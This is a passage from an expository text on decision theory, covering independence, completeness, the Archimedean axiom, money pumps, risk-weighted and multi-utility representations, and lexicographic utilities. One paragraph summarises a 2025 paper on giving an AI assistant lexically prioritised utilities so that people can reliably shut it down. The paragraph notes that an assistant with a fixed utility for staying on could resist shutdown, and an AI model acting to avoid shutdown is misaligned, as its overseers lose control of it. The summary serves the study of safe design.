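For example, an agent might calculate expected utilities but treat every lottery with an expected utility of 0.5 or less as equally bad. Let A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The agent prefers A to B, but it is indifferent between an even chance of A or C and an even chance of B or C, because these lotteries have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Its preferences are complete, transitive and Archimedean, and mixing two options with a third never reverses its preference between them. The first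 pump doesn't work on this agent, but no expected-utility function represents its preferences.

To deal with such ties, *Money-Pump Arguments* adds a dominance principle. If A⁻ is a soured version of A, then pA+(1-p)C ≻ pA⁻+(1-p)C. The agent in the example violates this, because below its threshold it doesn't mind a loss. Now suppose that A ≻ B and that the mixtures tie. If A is better than B by some margin, we can sour A slightly and still have A⁻ ≻ B. By dominance, the mixture with A⁻ is worse than the mixture with A. Since the mixture with A ties with the mixture with B, transitivity gives

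pB+(1-p)C ≻ pA⁻+(1-p)C.

So the agent prefers A⁻ to B but prefers the mixture with B, and the pump applies after all.

The dominance principle is a special case of independence that only compares an option with a soured version of itself. Gustafsson argues that this does not beg the question against Allais, whose preferences never conflict with it. The argument relies more heavily on transitivity and completeness. It needs completeness to rule out an agent who prefers A to B but has a preferential gap between the mixtures. Anyone who rejects completeness can therefore accept the money pump and still reject the form of independence used in the theorem.

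### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

Peter Hammond argued for independence in 1988 without relying on an exploiter. His paper starts from the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences" (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). Thoma explains the argument with a version of Allais's example in which the agent chooses only after part of the draw has taken place.

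In the first decision tree, Frieda gets $1M if one of tickets 1–89 comes up, and otherwise chooses between A and B. The second tree is the same, except that she gets nothing on tickets 1–89. Hammond requires that Frieda's choice between A and B depend only on the outcomes she can still reach. He also requires that her choices in each tree match the plan she would have picked if she had decided everything at the start.

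The same two options remain in both trees, so under the requirement to look only forward, she must choose A in both or B in both. If she chooses A, her plans amount to L₁ and L₃, and if she chooses B, they amount to L₂ and L₄. But at the start she would have picked L₁ and L₄, so she cannot satisfy both requirements. Given some technical assumptions, only an agent who maximises expected utility can satisfy them in every tree.

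Mark Machina replied in 1989 by rejecting the requirement to look only forward. On his view, a risk that the agent has already borne may still matter after it has failed to materialise, just as a meal already eaten affects what someone wants next. Frieda had an 89% chance of a million in the first tree and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. She may therefore choose A in the first and B in the second, which gives her L₁ and L₄ and satisfies the requirement to match her initial plan. She also doesn't pay the exploiter, because she would keep B at step 3 of the pump.

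Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she prefers a coin toss to either. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", these preferences violate independence, which implies that a mixture of two outcomes cannot be better than both. Suppose she tosses the coin and Abbie wins. If only the future matters, she should give the treat to Ben or toss again, since she prefers both options to giving it to Abbie. But she should do neither, because Abbie has won a fair toss.

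The example is convincing, but it's less clear that it supports Machina's view of Frieda. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abbie gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is plausibly a different final outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother chose her". If outcomes are described this way, the mother can look only forward and still respect the toss. If Frieda cares only about money, there is no such difference between her two trees. She would have to let a prize she didn't win determine her choice between two options whose possible results are the same for her. Machina can say that bearing a risk is part of what happens to a person and needs no further justification, but then bearing it begins to look like something Frieda cares about besides money.

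McClennen also rejects the requirement to look only forward, but he thinks Frieda keeps to the plan because she adopted it. Others keep that requirement and reject the requirement about plans. They think L₄ was never really available to Frieda, just as some critics thought the professorship was never really available to Mr. S. Rabinowicz argues in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) that the two responses are compatible, so an agent can look ahead and also adjust its preferences to a plan.

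Thoma uses this disagreement to attack the argument for independence itself. She thinks the right response depends on whether Frieda values lotteries in their own right or only as means to their outcomes. If Frieda values them in their own right, she'll act as Hammond predicts, but each choice serves the ends she has at the time, so we cannot show that she is irrational. If she values only outcomes, her loss is a reason to call her irrational. But then her attitudes to lotteries matter only as means to good outcomes, and she may set them aside when following them would leave her worse off. She can follow her original plan and keep her Allais preferences for choices she makes all at once.

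The second half of this dilemma is less secure than the first. An agent who sets aside a preference at the last node chooses an option it disprefers to another that is still open, and Gustafsson regards that as irrational for the reasons he gives against resolute choice. The first half also has a problem, as Thoma admits. If preferences over lotteries are ends in themselves, even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty become hard to defend, including ones that critics of independence want to keep. Katie Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), also rejects Hammond's argument but thinks that a related argument based on sure losses does better. That argument is closer to Frieda's pump, which needs only the premise that a rational agent does not pay for what it could keep for free, a weaker premise than Hammond's requirement about plans.

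### Risk-weighted expected utility

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way of choosing for someone who rejects independence. Expected utility theory can represent an agent's caution only through the utilities of outcomes. Buchak adds a risk function r, which determines how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. The function never decreases as that chance rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

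List the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best, x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent is sure to get at least the worst outcome, so that counts in full. Each step up to a better outcome then counts according to the chance of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets only a quarter of its value, so the agent is more cautious than its utilities alone would make it. (In this case the score equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery.)

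Let $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Then

REU(L₁) = 1 and REU(L₂) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901,

REU(L₃) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and REU(L₄) = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, as in Allais's example. In this theory, a shared branch matters because it can change how the other outcomes rank. Ticket 100 is the worst one to draw in L₂ but among the best in L₃, where tickets 1–89 are the worst. If the tickets rank in the same order in all the lotteries being compared, a shared branch still has no effect on the agent's preferences.

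Buchak presents r as part of instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends. Utilities measure how good each result would be, and probabilities measure how likely it is. Neither determines how much a better result in one case can make up for a worse result in another. Expected utility theory requires agents to weigh results in proportion to their probabilities, but Buchak thinks rational agents may differ on this. She also resists counting risk as part of the outcomes, because the spread of a lottery's results is a feature of the whole lottery, not of any one outcome.

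Her agents face the same money pumps as anyone else who violates independence. They may also refuse free information. Suppose the agent with these numbers must choose between L₁ and L₂, and someone offers to reveal first whether the draw is one of tickets 1–89. If it is, the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble on $5M scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so the agent would gamble. Listening therefore leads to L₂ overall, which scores 0.9901. Choosing L₁ without listening scores 1, so the agent would pay a little not to hear the information.

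I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never has this problem. Whatever it learns, it can still choose as it would have without the information, and it switches only when switching has a higher expected utility. Averaged over everything it might learn, its expected utility is therefore at least as high as if it had learned nothing.

Buchak accepts that her theory sometimes recommends not looking, and argues that this can be rational because information can lead the agent to a choice that turns out worse. Here it would lead the agent to give up a certain million, and one time in a hundred the agent would then end up with nothing. Someone who gives extra weight to bad results may prefer not to run that risk. This is consistent with the theory's account of risk, but it will not persuade anyone who already doubts that account. The agent is protecting itself from a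 choice that it would endorse if it knew more.

A different objection is based on the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a bet that costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. By the law of large numbers, someone who takes it many times will very likely gain close to £0.10 per bet on average. A risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money values a single bet at −0.40 + 0.25 = −0.15, so it refuses. If it refuses a thousand such bets one by one, it gives up an almost certain gain of about £100.

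The agent can avoid this by treating the thousand bets as a single lottery. The total varies little compared with its average, so even with r(p) = p² the package scores well above zero. But then the agent must decide which choices to group together, and whether it accepts a given bet can depend on the grouping. The long-run argument is also limited, because many decisions do not come in long series of similar size. If someone puts all her money each year into a venture that has a 20% chance of paying back tenfold and otherwise pays nothing, she doubles her stake on average each year but is almost certain to be ruined within ten years.

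### Is it better to give up independence or completeness?

Allais's and Ellsberg's examples led many theorists to weaken independence but keep ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that they had weakened the wrong axiom. The philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed a theory that keeps independence but allows incomplete preferences, and Seidenfeld compared how the two kinds of theory handle sequences of choices.

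Buchak's more recent formula can illustrate the difficulty he saw. Let b be a gamble with an even chance of $5M or nothing. Its value is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, using the same numbers as before. Let a be a smaller certain sum with a utility of 0.5, so that the agent is indifferent between a and b. Suppose that a fair coin gives the agent $5M on heads and either a or b on tails.

- If tails gives b, the agent has a 75% chance of $5M, which scores 0.75² × 2 = 1.125.
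- If tails gives a, the agent is sure of at least a and has an even chance of $5M, which scores 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.875.

A guaranteed million scores 1. So the agent would turn down a guaranteed million for the coin toss if tails led to b, but not if tails led to a. Yet if the coin did land tails, the agent would be indifferent between a and b. Seidenfeld considers this incoherent. In his view, replacing an option at a later node with another that the agent would find equally good at that node should not change the agent's choice at the start. An agent who ranks all options but violates independence cannot always meet this condition.

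Levi's theory avoids the problem. If two options tie, independence ensures that mixing each with the same third lottery produces another tie, so replacing one with the other doesn't change how the agent ranks the mixture. When the agent instead has a preference gap between the options, it doesn't regard them as equally good and need not treat them as interchangeable.

Rabinowicz rejected Seidenfeld's proof that a rational agent may replace indifferent options at later nodes. Seidenfeld answered that the proof is meant only for agents whose preferences stay stable throughout the sequence. Rabinowicz replied in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), which tries to clarify what such stability involves. This matters because an agent who violates independence may have a reason to stop being indifferent between two options. Before the toss, it wants its later self to choose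 b over a. If it can keep that preference after the toss, it is not indifferent between a and b when tails comes up, so there is no indifferent option to substitute.

Steele thinks that the argument depends on how we model a future choice between tied options, and that, understood this way, it is much more persuasive than its critics have supposed. The agent might plan to break the tie in favour of b. But if someone then adds a penny to a, an agent who considers only what lies ahead will take a, which again makes the toss worth less than the million. Adding a penny at a later node would therefore lower the value of the whole plan by about a quarter of the utility of a million dollars.

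The comparison covers only Levi's way of giving up completeness. The *Editors' Note* to the later exchange in *Economics and Philosophy* stresses that Seidenfeld cleared only that proposal of incoherence. In that exchange, McClennen still preferred to give up independence, while Hammond defended both axioms. An agent with incomplete preferences who avoids this particular incoherence may still make some dominated choices.

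## What replaces the utility function when completeness or the Archimedean axiom is dropped?

Isaac Levi's theory keeps independence but allows preferential gaps, so no single utility function can represent every preference it permits. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), the two envisioned a theory without it but never developed one. Others later did, replacing the single utility function with a set of them. If the agent instead gives up the Archimedean axiom, one function is still enough, but its values are lists of numbers.

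### Nora with two utility functions

Suppose Nora judges holidays by two utility functions at once, the first of which gives more weight to swimming and the second to quiet. Each holiday then has a pair of utilities:

- A, a week at the coast: (3, 1)
- B, a week in the mountains: (1, 3)
- C, a week at a lake: (1.5, 1.5)

She weakly prefers one lottery to another when its expected utility is at least as high on both functions, and strictly prefers it if it is also higher on at least one. She is indifferent between two lotteries if their expected utilities are equal on both functions, and has a preferential gap if each lottery has the higher expected utility on one function.

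She has a gap between any two of these holidays. For example, the coast scores higher than the lake on the first function and lower on the second. A free breakfast that adds 0.1 to both of the coast's scores raises them to (3.1, 1.1), but she still doesn't prefer the coast to the mountains.

Now the organiser offers her a coin toss between the coast and the mountains. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 on the first function and also 2 on the second, so she prefers it to the lake, although she prefers neither the coast nor the mountains to the lake.

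In general, a multi-utility representation is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≿ M exactly when EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ(L) is the expected utility of L on the function u. A committee that prefers one lottery to another only when all its members agree has preferences of this kind.

### The multi-utility theorem

Robert Aumann published the first systematic treatment in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single function that gives L a higher expected utility than M if L ≻ M, and the same expected utility if L ∼ M. The sum of Nora's two functions meets this condition, with 4 for the coast, 4 for the mountains and 3 for the lake. But so does ten times the first function plus the second, with 31, 13 and 16.5. The lake comes below the mountains on one and above them on the other, and neither shows that her preferences don't rank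 the two. We therefore can't recover her preferences from a function of this kind. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It needed a stronger continuity condition, unless finitely many linear functions defined the preferences.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of functions can represent such preferences exactly. An anonymised manuscript with the same title and abstract, Manolo (2002), gives the conditions in full:

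- The outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, and so do all sums of money from $0 to $1M, but sums without an upper limit do not.
- Preferences are transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Independence holds for weak preference: if L ≿ M, then pL+(1-p)N ≿ pM+(1-p)N.
- Weak preference is closed, which means that it survives limits. If Lₙ ≿ Mₙ for every n, and the lotteries Lₙ approach L while the lotteries Mₙ approach M, then L ≿ M.

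For outcomes of the first kind, preferences satisfy the other three conditions if and only if they have a multi-utility representation by continuous functions.

With finitely many outcomes, we can see where the functions come from by looking at swaps. If Nora gives up the lake for the coin toss, the probabilities of A, B and C change by 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Independence implies that whether she would accept a swap depends only on these changes, not on the lottery she starts from. It also lets us scale an acceptable change up or down, and transitivity lets us add two acceptable changes together. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with straight sides that meet at the point of no change, and closedness ensures that the cone includes those sides.

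We can carve any such cone out of the whole space by making flat cuts through its tip. Each cut amounts to a condition of the form

0.5u(A) + 0.5u(B) − u(C) ≥ 0,

with the same u for every swap, so each cut is a utility function. An agent with complete preferences accepts every change or its reverse. Its cone fills half the space (or all of it, if the agent is indifferent between everything), and one cut is enough.

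More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. If L has at least as high an expected utility as M under both of Nora's functions, it also does under every weighted average of them, so adding the averages to the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. Multiplying one function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change them either. Manolo proves that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations generate the same closed collection of functions from each. For an agent with a single function, this reduces to the familiar rule that v = au + b, with a > 0.

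Dubra and colleagues left open whether a weaker form of continuity would be enough for their 2004 theorem. One candidate, mixture continuity, concerns only lotteries along a line of mixtures. It requires that if mixing any amount of L into M, however small, gives something better than N, then M is at least as good as N. McCarthy and colleagues show that this is enough when each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes drawn from a countable list. It is not enough for the 2004 theorem when the number of outcomes is infinite.

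### Should the coin toss beat the lake?

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, objects to preferences like Nora's for the coin toss. He proposes a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Nora violates this because the toss can only give her the coast or the mountains, and she prefers neither to the lake.

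Negative Dominance is hard to deny when preferences are complete. If no outcome of L is better than any outcome of M, completeness makes every outcome of M at least as good as every outcome of L, so nobody would choose L over M. That inference fails when preferences have gaps. Lederman proves that if gaps are common enough, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some further plausible conditions. He takes this as a reason to explore theories that keep the gaps and weaken independence, and shows that one such theory is consistent.

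Nora can defend the toss by considering how she might later fill the gap in her preferences. Any weighted average of her two utility functions gives the toss a value of 2 and the lake 1.5, so she will think the toss was better however she comes to weigh swimming against quiet. Lederman's argument instead considers each way the coin might land. Either way, she gets a holiday that she doesn't prefer to the lake. This resembles the case for independence, which also relies on the idea that only one branch of a lottery happens. But the case for independence starts from preferences within each branch, and Nora has none here.

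Extending such reasoning to gaps can easily go too far. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied a stronger principle, which says that if L has a gap with M, and L′ has a gap with M′, then a mixture of L and L′ has a gap with the same mixture of M and M′. Nora might be offered a coin toss between the coast and the mountains, either with breakfast or without. She has a gap between the coast with breakfast and the mountains without it, and another between the mountains with breakfast and the coast without it, so the principle would stop her from preferring the toss with breakfast. Negative Dominance allows that preference, because it lets her compare the coast with breakfast to the coast without it.

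### Choosing when nothing is best

If Nora can choose the coast, the mountains or the lake, none is at least as good as both of the others, so she has no best option to take. One rule, often called maximality, permits any option unless she prefers another available option to it, and therefore permits all three holidays.

Another rule permits an option only if it is best on some utility function in her set. Levi called such options E-admissible. With a weight of w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, the coast is worth 1 + 2w, the mountains 3 − 2w and the lake 1.5. The better of the coast and the mountains is never worth less than 2, so the lake is never best and the rule excludes it.

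The set must include the weighted averages for this rule to make sense. Suppose the menu also had a week on an island worth (2.5, 2.5). The coast beats it on Nora's first function and the mountains beat it on her second, so if we consulted only those two, the rule would exclude the island. Yet with equal weights the island is worth 2.5 and the others 2 or less. The two functions alone and the set with all their averages represent the same preferences, so a rule that distinguished between them would be responding to something other than her preferences. (We also need to give both functions some weight. Otherwise an option worth (3, 0) would tie for best with the coast on the first function, although Nora prefers the coast.)

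One argument for maximality is that Nora prefers neither alternative to the lake, so there seems to be nothing wrong with choosing it. Another is that the other rule lets her choose the lake when the only alternative is the coast, or only the mountains, but forbids it when both are available. The argument against maximality is that no way of weighing swimming against quiet makes the lake the best of the three. If she has a coin, she can make the toss herself, which adds an option worth (2, 2) to the menu. That option beats the lake, so both rules then exclude the lake. With finitely many options and finitely many utility functions, the two rules always agree if the agent can randomise freely. They can differ when it can't, as when Nora has to book before she can toss a coin.

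A cautious person might choose the option whose lower number is highest, but this rule needs a way to compare the scales of the two functions, which Nora's preferences don't supply. On the figures above, the rule picks the lake, at 1.5. The scale of each function is arbitrary, so we can double the second function without changing the preferences it represents. The holidays are then worth (3, 2), (1, 6) and (1.5, 3), and the rule picks the coast.

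Someone who dislikes gaps might also try to turn them into ties by counting one option as at least as good as another when at least one function gives it at least as high a value. This makes preferences complete but no longer transitive. The coast with breakfast would tie with the mountains, and the mountains would tie with the coast without breakfast, but the coast would still be better with breakfast than without.

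Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study the same trade-off for agents with one utility function but several probability distributions. In their general model, an agent has several "selves", each with its own set of distributions. A self supports an option over another if all its distributions favour it, and the agent accepts the comparison if at least one self supports it. In the reverse procedure, every self must have at least one distribution that favours the option. Completeness corresponds to accepting comparisons that pass either procedure, and a weakened form of transitivity corresponds to accepting only those that pass both. For lotteries with known probabilities, *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a similar representation that requires only independence and the condition that every lottery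 is at least as good as itself, without transitivity or continuity.

### Utilities as lists of numbers

An agent who gives up the Archimedean axiom but keeps completeness can still compare every pair of options, but some outcomes matter infinitely more to it than others. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that such an agent still maximises expected utility if utilities are vectors, or lists of numbers, compared lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The agent prefers the option with the higher first number and considers the second number only if the first numbers are equal.

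Take an agent who likes sweets but will accept no risk of death to get them. Life with two sweets has the utility (0, 2), life with one sweet (0, 1) and death (−1, 0). A gamble that gives two sweets with probability p and otherwise death has the expected utility

p(0, 2) + (1 − p)(−1, 0) = (p − 1, 2p).

The gamble on two sweets, with probability p of survival, has a first number below zero whenever p is below 1. The agent therefore prefers one sweet for certain however small the risk of death, which violates the Archimedean axiom. The number of sweets still matters when two options carry the same risk of death. At a risk of 0.001, the agent prefers a gamble on two sweets, with utility (−0.001, 1.998), to a gamble on one, with utility (−0.001, 0.999).

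Giving death a very large negative utility would not have the same effect. If one sweet is worth 1, two sweets 2 and death minus a million, the agent accepts the gamble whenever the risk of death is below about one in a million. A utility of minus infinity is worse, because every lottery with any chance of death would then have the same expected utility, and the agent would be indifferent between a one-in-a-million risk and certain death.

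Hausner's theorem needs the stronger, two-way form of independence for weak preference. The form for strict preference implies it only if the Archimedean axiom also holds. For example, an agent might always prefer a lower risk of death. When two lotteries carry the same nonzero risk, it prefers the one with the better chance of a lemon sweet rather than an orange one, but when there is no risk, it doesn't care about the flavour. These preferences are complete and transitive, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion preserves any strict preference between them. But the agent is indifferent between a lemon sweet and an orange sweet, while it prefers an even chance of the lemon sweet or death to an even chance of the orange sweet or death. Because of that indifference, the two sweets would need the same vector. The two gambles would then have the same vector too, so no assignment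 of vectors represents this agent.

With n outcomes, the vectors never need more than n − 1 numbers. The n probabilities in a lottery must add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. Requiring two lotteries to tie on the first number removes at least one of these degrees of freedom, and each further number that can still break a tie removes another. The three outcomes in the example can therefore require two numbers, but no more. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no such limit. McCarthy and colleagues describe lexicographic orders with any number of levels of importance, including orders with no most important level.

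We could change the utility of death from (−1, 0) to (−1, 500) without affecting any preference, because the second number matters only between lotteries with the same risk of death, and the change adds the same amount to both. A set of real-valued functions can't represent these preferences either. Any function that never ranks two lotteries against the agent's preferences must give two sweets no more utility than one, since otherwise it would rank the gamble on two sweets higher when the risk of death was small enough. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) gives a corresponding result for lexicographic preferences without lotteries. The continuous functions compatible with them are all multiples of a single function, so a set of such functions represents nothing more than that one function does.

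In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply vector utilities to an artificial assistant that must let people shut it down. They argue that the assistant cannot be both useful and reliably open to shutdown if its utility is the sum of a fixed value for staying on or shutting down and a value for its task. They therefore let the first value depend on what the human has said, and give it lexical priority over the task. An assistant that compared expected utilities in this way would obey however much the task was worth, but it would also give up any amount of the task for the slightest increase in the chance that it obeys.

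### Why gaps cost more than completeness

Nora's preferences under her two functions also violate the Archimedean axiom, although she considers nothing infinitely good or bad. Let a week at home be worth (0, 0), and let M be a ticket with a two-in-three chance of the lake and otherwise home, which is worth (1, 1). She prefers the coast, at (3, 1), to M because it is higher on the first function and equal on the second. She also prefers M to home. A ticket that gives the coast with probability p and otherwise home is worth (3p, p). Whenever p is below 1, its second value is also below 1, so she does not prefer it to M.

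She could avoid this by strictly preferring an option only when it is ahead on both functions. The coast would no longer beat M, and the Archimedean axiom would hold, since a small enough chance of something else doesn't remove a lead on both functions. But weak preference would not be closed. A coast week with a little extra quiet, worth (3, 1.1), (3, 1.01) or (3, 1.001), is better than M, but the plain coast week that these values approach is not even weakly preferred to M.

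Her preferences can't be both closed and Archimedean if they satisfy independence and leave the coast and the mountains unranked. Suppose they are both, and that she prefers the coast and the mountains to home. Consider tickets that give the coast with probability p and otherwise home, and let q be the highest p at which the coast and the mountains are both at least as good as the ticket. This highest p exists because her preferences are closed. It is below 1 because at 1 the ticket is the coast itself, which she doesn't rank against the mountains.

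The ticket at q cannot tie with the coast, since the mountains would then be at least as good as the coast, and it cannot tie with the mountains for the same reason. So both holidays are strictly better than the ticket. Independence and the Archimedean axiom then let us raise the chance of the coast slightly while keeping the ticket worse than both, which contradicts the choice of q.

David Schmeidler had published a general result of this kind in 1971, for preferences over any connected set of options (one that doesn't fall into separate pieces). He showed that transitive preferences must be complete if they include at least one strict preference and meet two conditions for every option. The sets of options at least as good and at most as good must be closed, and the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options must be open. He did not need lotteries or independence. *Continuity and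 completeness under risk* (Dubra 2011) applies the result to lotteries. It shows that, given independence and at least one strict preference, any two of completeness, the Archimedean axiom and closedness imply the third. The proof, first circulated as a working paper (Dubra 2010), covers finitely many outcomes and derives Schmeidler's open and closed sets from the axioms.

| Preferences | Complete | Archimedean | Closed |
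|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | yes | yes | yes |
| Two functions, better if ahead on one and behind on neither | no | no | yes |
| Two functions, better only if ahead on both | no | yes | no |
| Lexicographic | yes | no | no |

(Lexicographic preferences aren't closed because one sweet for certain is better than two sweets with any risk of death, however small, but not better than two sweets with no risk.)

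Dubra's Archimedean axiom requires that if L ≻ M, then for any lottery N, some mixture of L and N is still better than M. The usual axiom is weaker because it requires this only when N is worse than M. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) gives an example where the difference matters. In a version with holidays, someone compares two tickets only if they give the same chance of the mountains, and then prefers the one with the higher chance of the coast. These preferences satisfy independence, the usual Archimedean axiom and closedness, but never rank the mountains against home.

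With the usual axiom, some gaps can remain, but only between two options when no third option is better than both and none is worse than both. McCarthy and Mikkola point out that realistic gaps aren't like that, because someone who can't rank two options can easily imagine a third that is better than both. Nora, for example, could imagine the coast with the quiet of the mountains. Giving up independence may not allow such gaps either. Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, obtain Dubra's result from weaker conditions, including betweenness, which roughly requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them.

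Theorists often treat the continuity conditions as harmless technicalities and completeness as the doubtful axiom. McCarthy and Mikkola therefore describe their theorem as an impossibility result, but note that someone who finds both conditions compelling could use it as a new argument for completeness. That person would have to explain what is wrong with Nora when she violates one of them. Her violation of the Archimedean axiom is much milder than that of the agent with the sweets. She does not think the ticket for the coast is worse than M at every p, and at a high p she merely stops ranking them. The alternative is to prefer an option only when it scores higher on both functions. This seems harder to accept, because she could no longer say that more swimming with the same quiet is an improvement.

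### Giving up both axioms

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas proved in a 2017 paper that a set of lexicographic utilities can represent preferences that satisfy independence and transitivity, even without completeness or any continuity condition. The agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when every vector-valued function in the set ranks L at least as high as M.

Nora's original preferences are a special case. Suppose one function compares her swimming utility first and her quiet utility second, and the other reverses the order. Both functions rank L at least as high as M exactly when L is at least as good as M on both swimming and quiet, which is Nora's original rule. Since each function is lexicographic, it is less surprising that her preferences violate the Archimedean axiom.

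The combination has a different effect if the functions have the same first priority. Suppose both put survival first, followed by swimming in one and quiet in the other. Nora now always prefers the holiday with the lower risk of death, and the gap in her preferences between the coast and the mountains remains only if the two are exactly equally safe. Real journeys hardly ever are, so safety would settle nearly every choice between them.

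## Are there good reasons to leave two options unranked?

Nora's two utility functions represent her as not ranking the coast against the mountains, but they don't show that this is rational. Perhaps she hasn't thought hard enough, or ranks the two holidays without knowing it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. They wrote in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two alternatives he prefers nor that they are equally desirable. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of all the axioms. He wrote that the others also misdescribe real people, but that he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*).

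### The small-improvement argument

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Call her Ines. Let L be the legal career, M the musical one, and L⁺ the same legal career with $500 more a year.

1. Ines prefers neither L to M nor M to L.
2. She prefers L⁺ to L.
3. She does not prefer L⁺ to M.
4. If she were indifferent between L and M, she would prefer L⁺ to M.
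5. So she is not indifferent between L and M, and has a preferential gap between them.

Steps 1 to 3 describe her attitudes. The argument depends on step 4, which follows from transitivity. If L ∼ M, then L ≿ M, and since L⁺ ≿ L, it follows that L⁺ ≿ M. If M ≿ L⁺ also held, then L ≿ M ≿ L⁺ would give L ≿ L⁺, which contradicts step 2. So L⁺ ≻ M.

The options can be much more or much less serious than careers. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save his mother from a flood or his father from an avalanche, but not both. He then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling, but only to relatives of flood victims. He would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't help him decide whom to save. In another of their examples, someone can't choose between bowling and a picnic, and still can't when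 the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

### When does the argument reveal a gap?

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, point out that the argument also works with a slightly worse version of an option, or with a different version that is equally good. For example, a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She is indifferent between the two concerts, yet prefers the second one to the opera because of one song. If she were indifferent between the opera and the first concert, she should also be indifferent between the opera and the second.

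Each version relies on a different part of transitivity:

- Improvement: if L⁺ ≻ L and L ∼ M, then L⁺ ≻ M.
- Worsening: if M ∼ L and L ≻ L⁻, then M ≻ L⁻.
- Equally good variant: if L′ ∼ L and L ∼ M, then L′ ∼ M.

Van Hees and colleagues prove that the argument is valid for three given options if and only if the agent's preferences among them satisfy that version's condition.

A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough if we only want to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three. It requires that an agent not strictly prefer Y to X if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y. Suppose Ines is indifferent between L and M after all. If she also weakly preferred M to L⁺, the chain L ≿ M ≿ L⁺ would lead from L to L⁺, which she strictly prefers to L. Suzumura consistency rules this out, so she does not weakly prefer M to L⁺. By step 3 she does not prefer L⁺ to M either, so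 the gap is between M and L⁺ instead of between L and M.

But the judgements in steps 1 to 3 don't guarantee even this weaker condition. They also fit

L⁺ ≻ L, L ∼ M and M ∼ L⁺.

These preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, but they violate transitivity in the same way as Nora's taste in sugared coffee. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) therefore argues that such cases count against completeness only if we already have a reason to prefer transitivity to completeness. Someone who assumes completeness can instead treat Ines's preferences as a counterexample to transitivity.

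Gustafsson's argument with the wheel and three tickets provides such a reason, since it works on every set of preferences with this pattern. If Ines's ties are real, dominance gives her a strict cycle over tickets for the three careers, and the Upfront Money Pump applies. If she has gaps instead, dominance gives her no cycle, because no ticket is at least as good as another on every colour. Van Hees and colleagues similarly conclude that small-improvement cases may cause trouble for rational choice only if the agent's ranking is complete. However, an agent with gaps faces other money pumps.

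### Four explanations

Suppose Ines finds music more fulfilling than law, but law pays $25,000 a year more. She thinks the extra fulfilment is worth between $10,000 and $40,000 a year, but she can't narrow it down. If it were worth $20,000, law would be better, and if it were worth $30,000, music would be. Raising the law salary by $500 moves the break-even point from $25,000 to $25,500, which is still well inside her range. We can explain her difficulty in at least four ways.

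Raz would say that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If Ines's preferences follow this judgement, she ranks one career above another only when it is better on every figure in her range. She therefore prefers L⁺ to L but leaves both unranked against M, which violates completeness.

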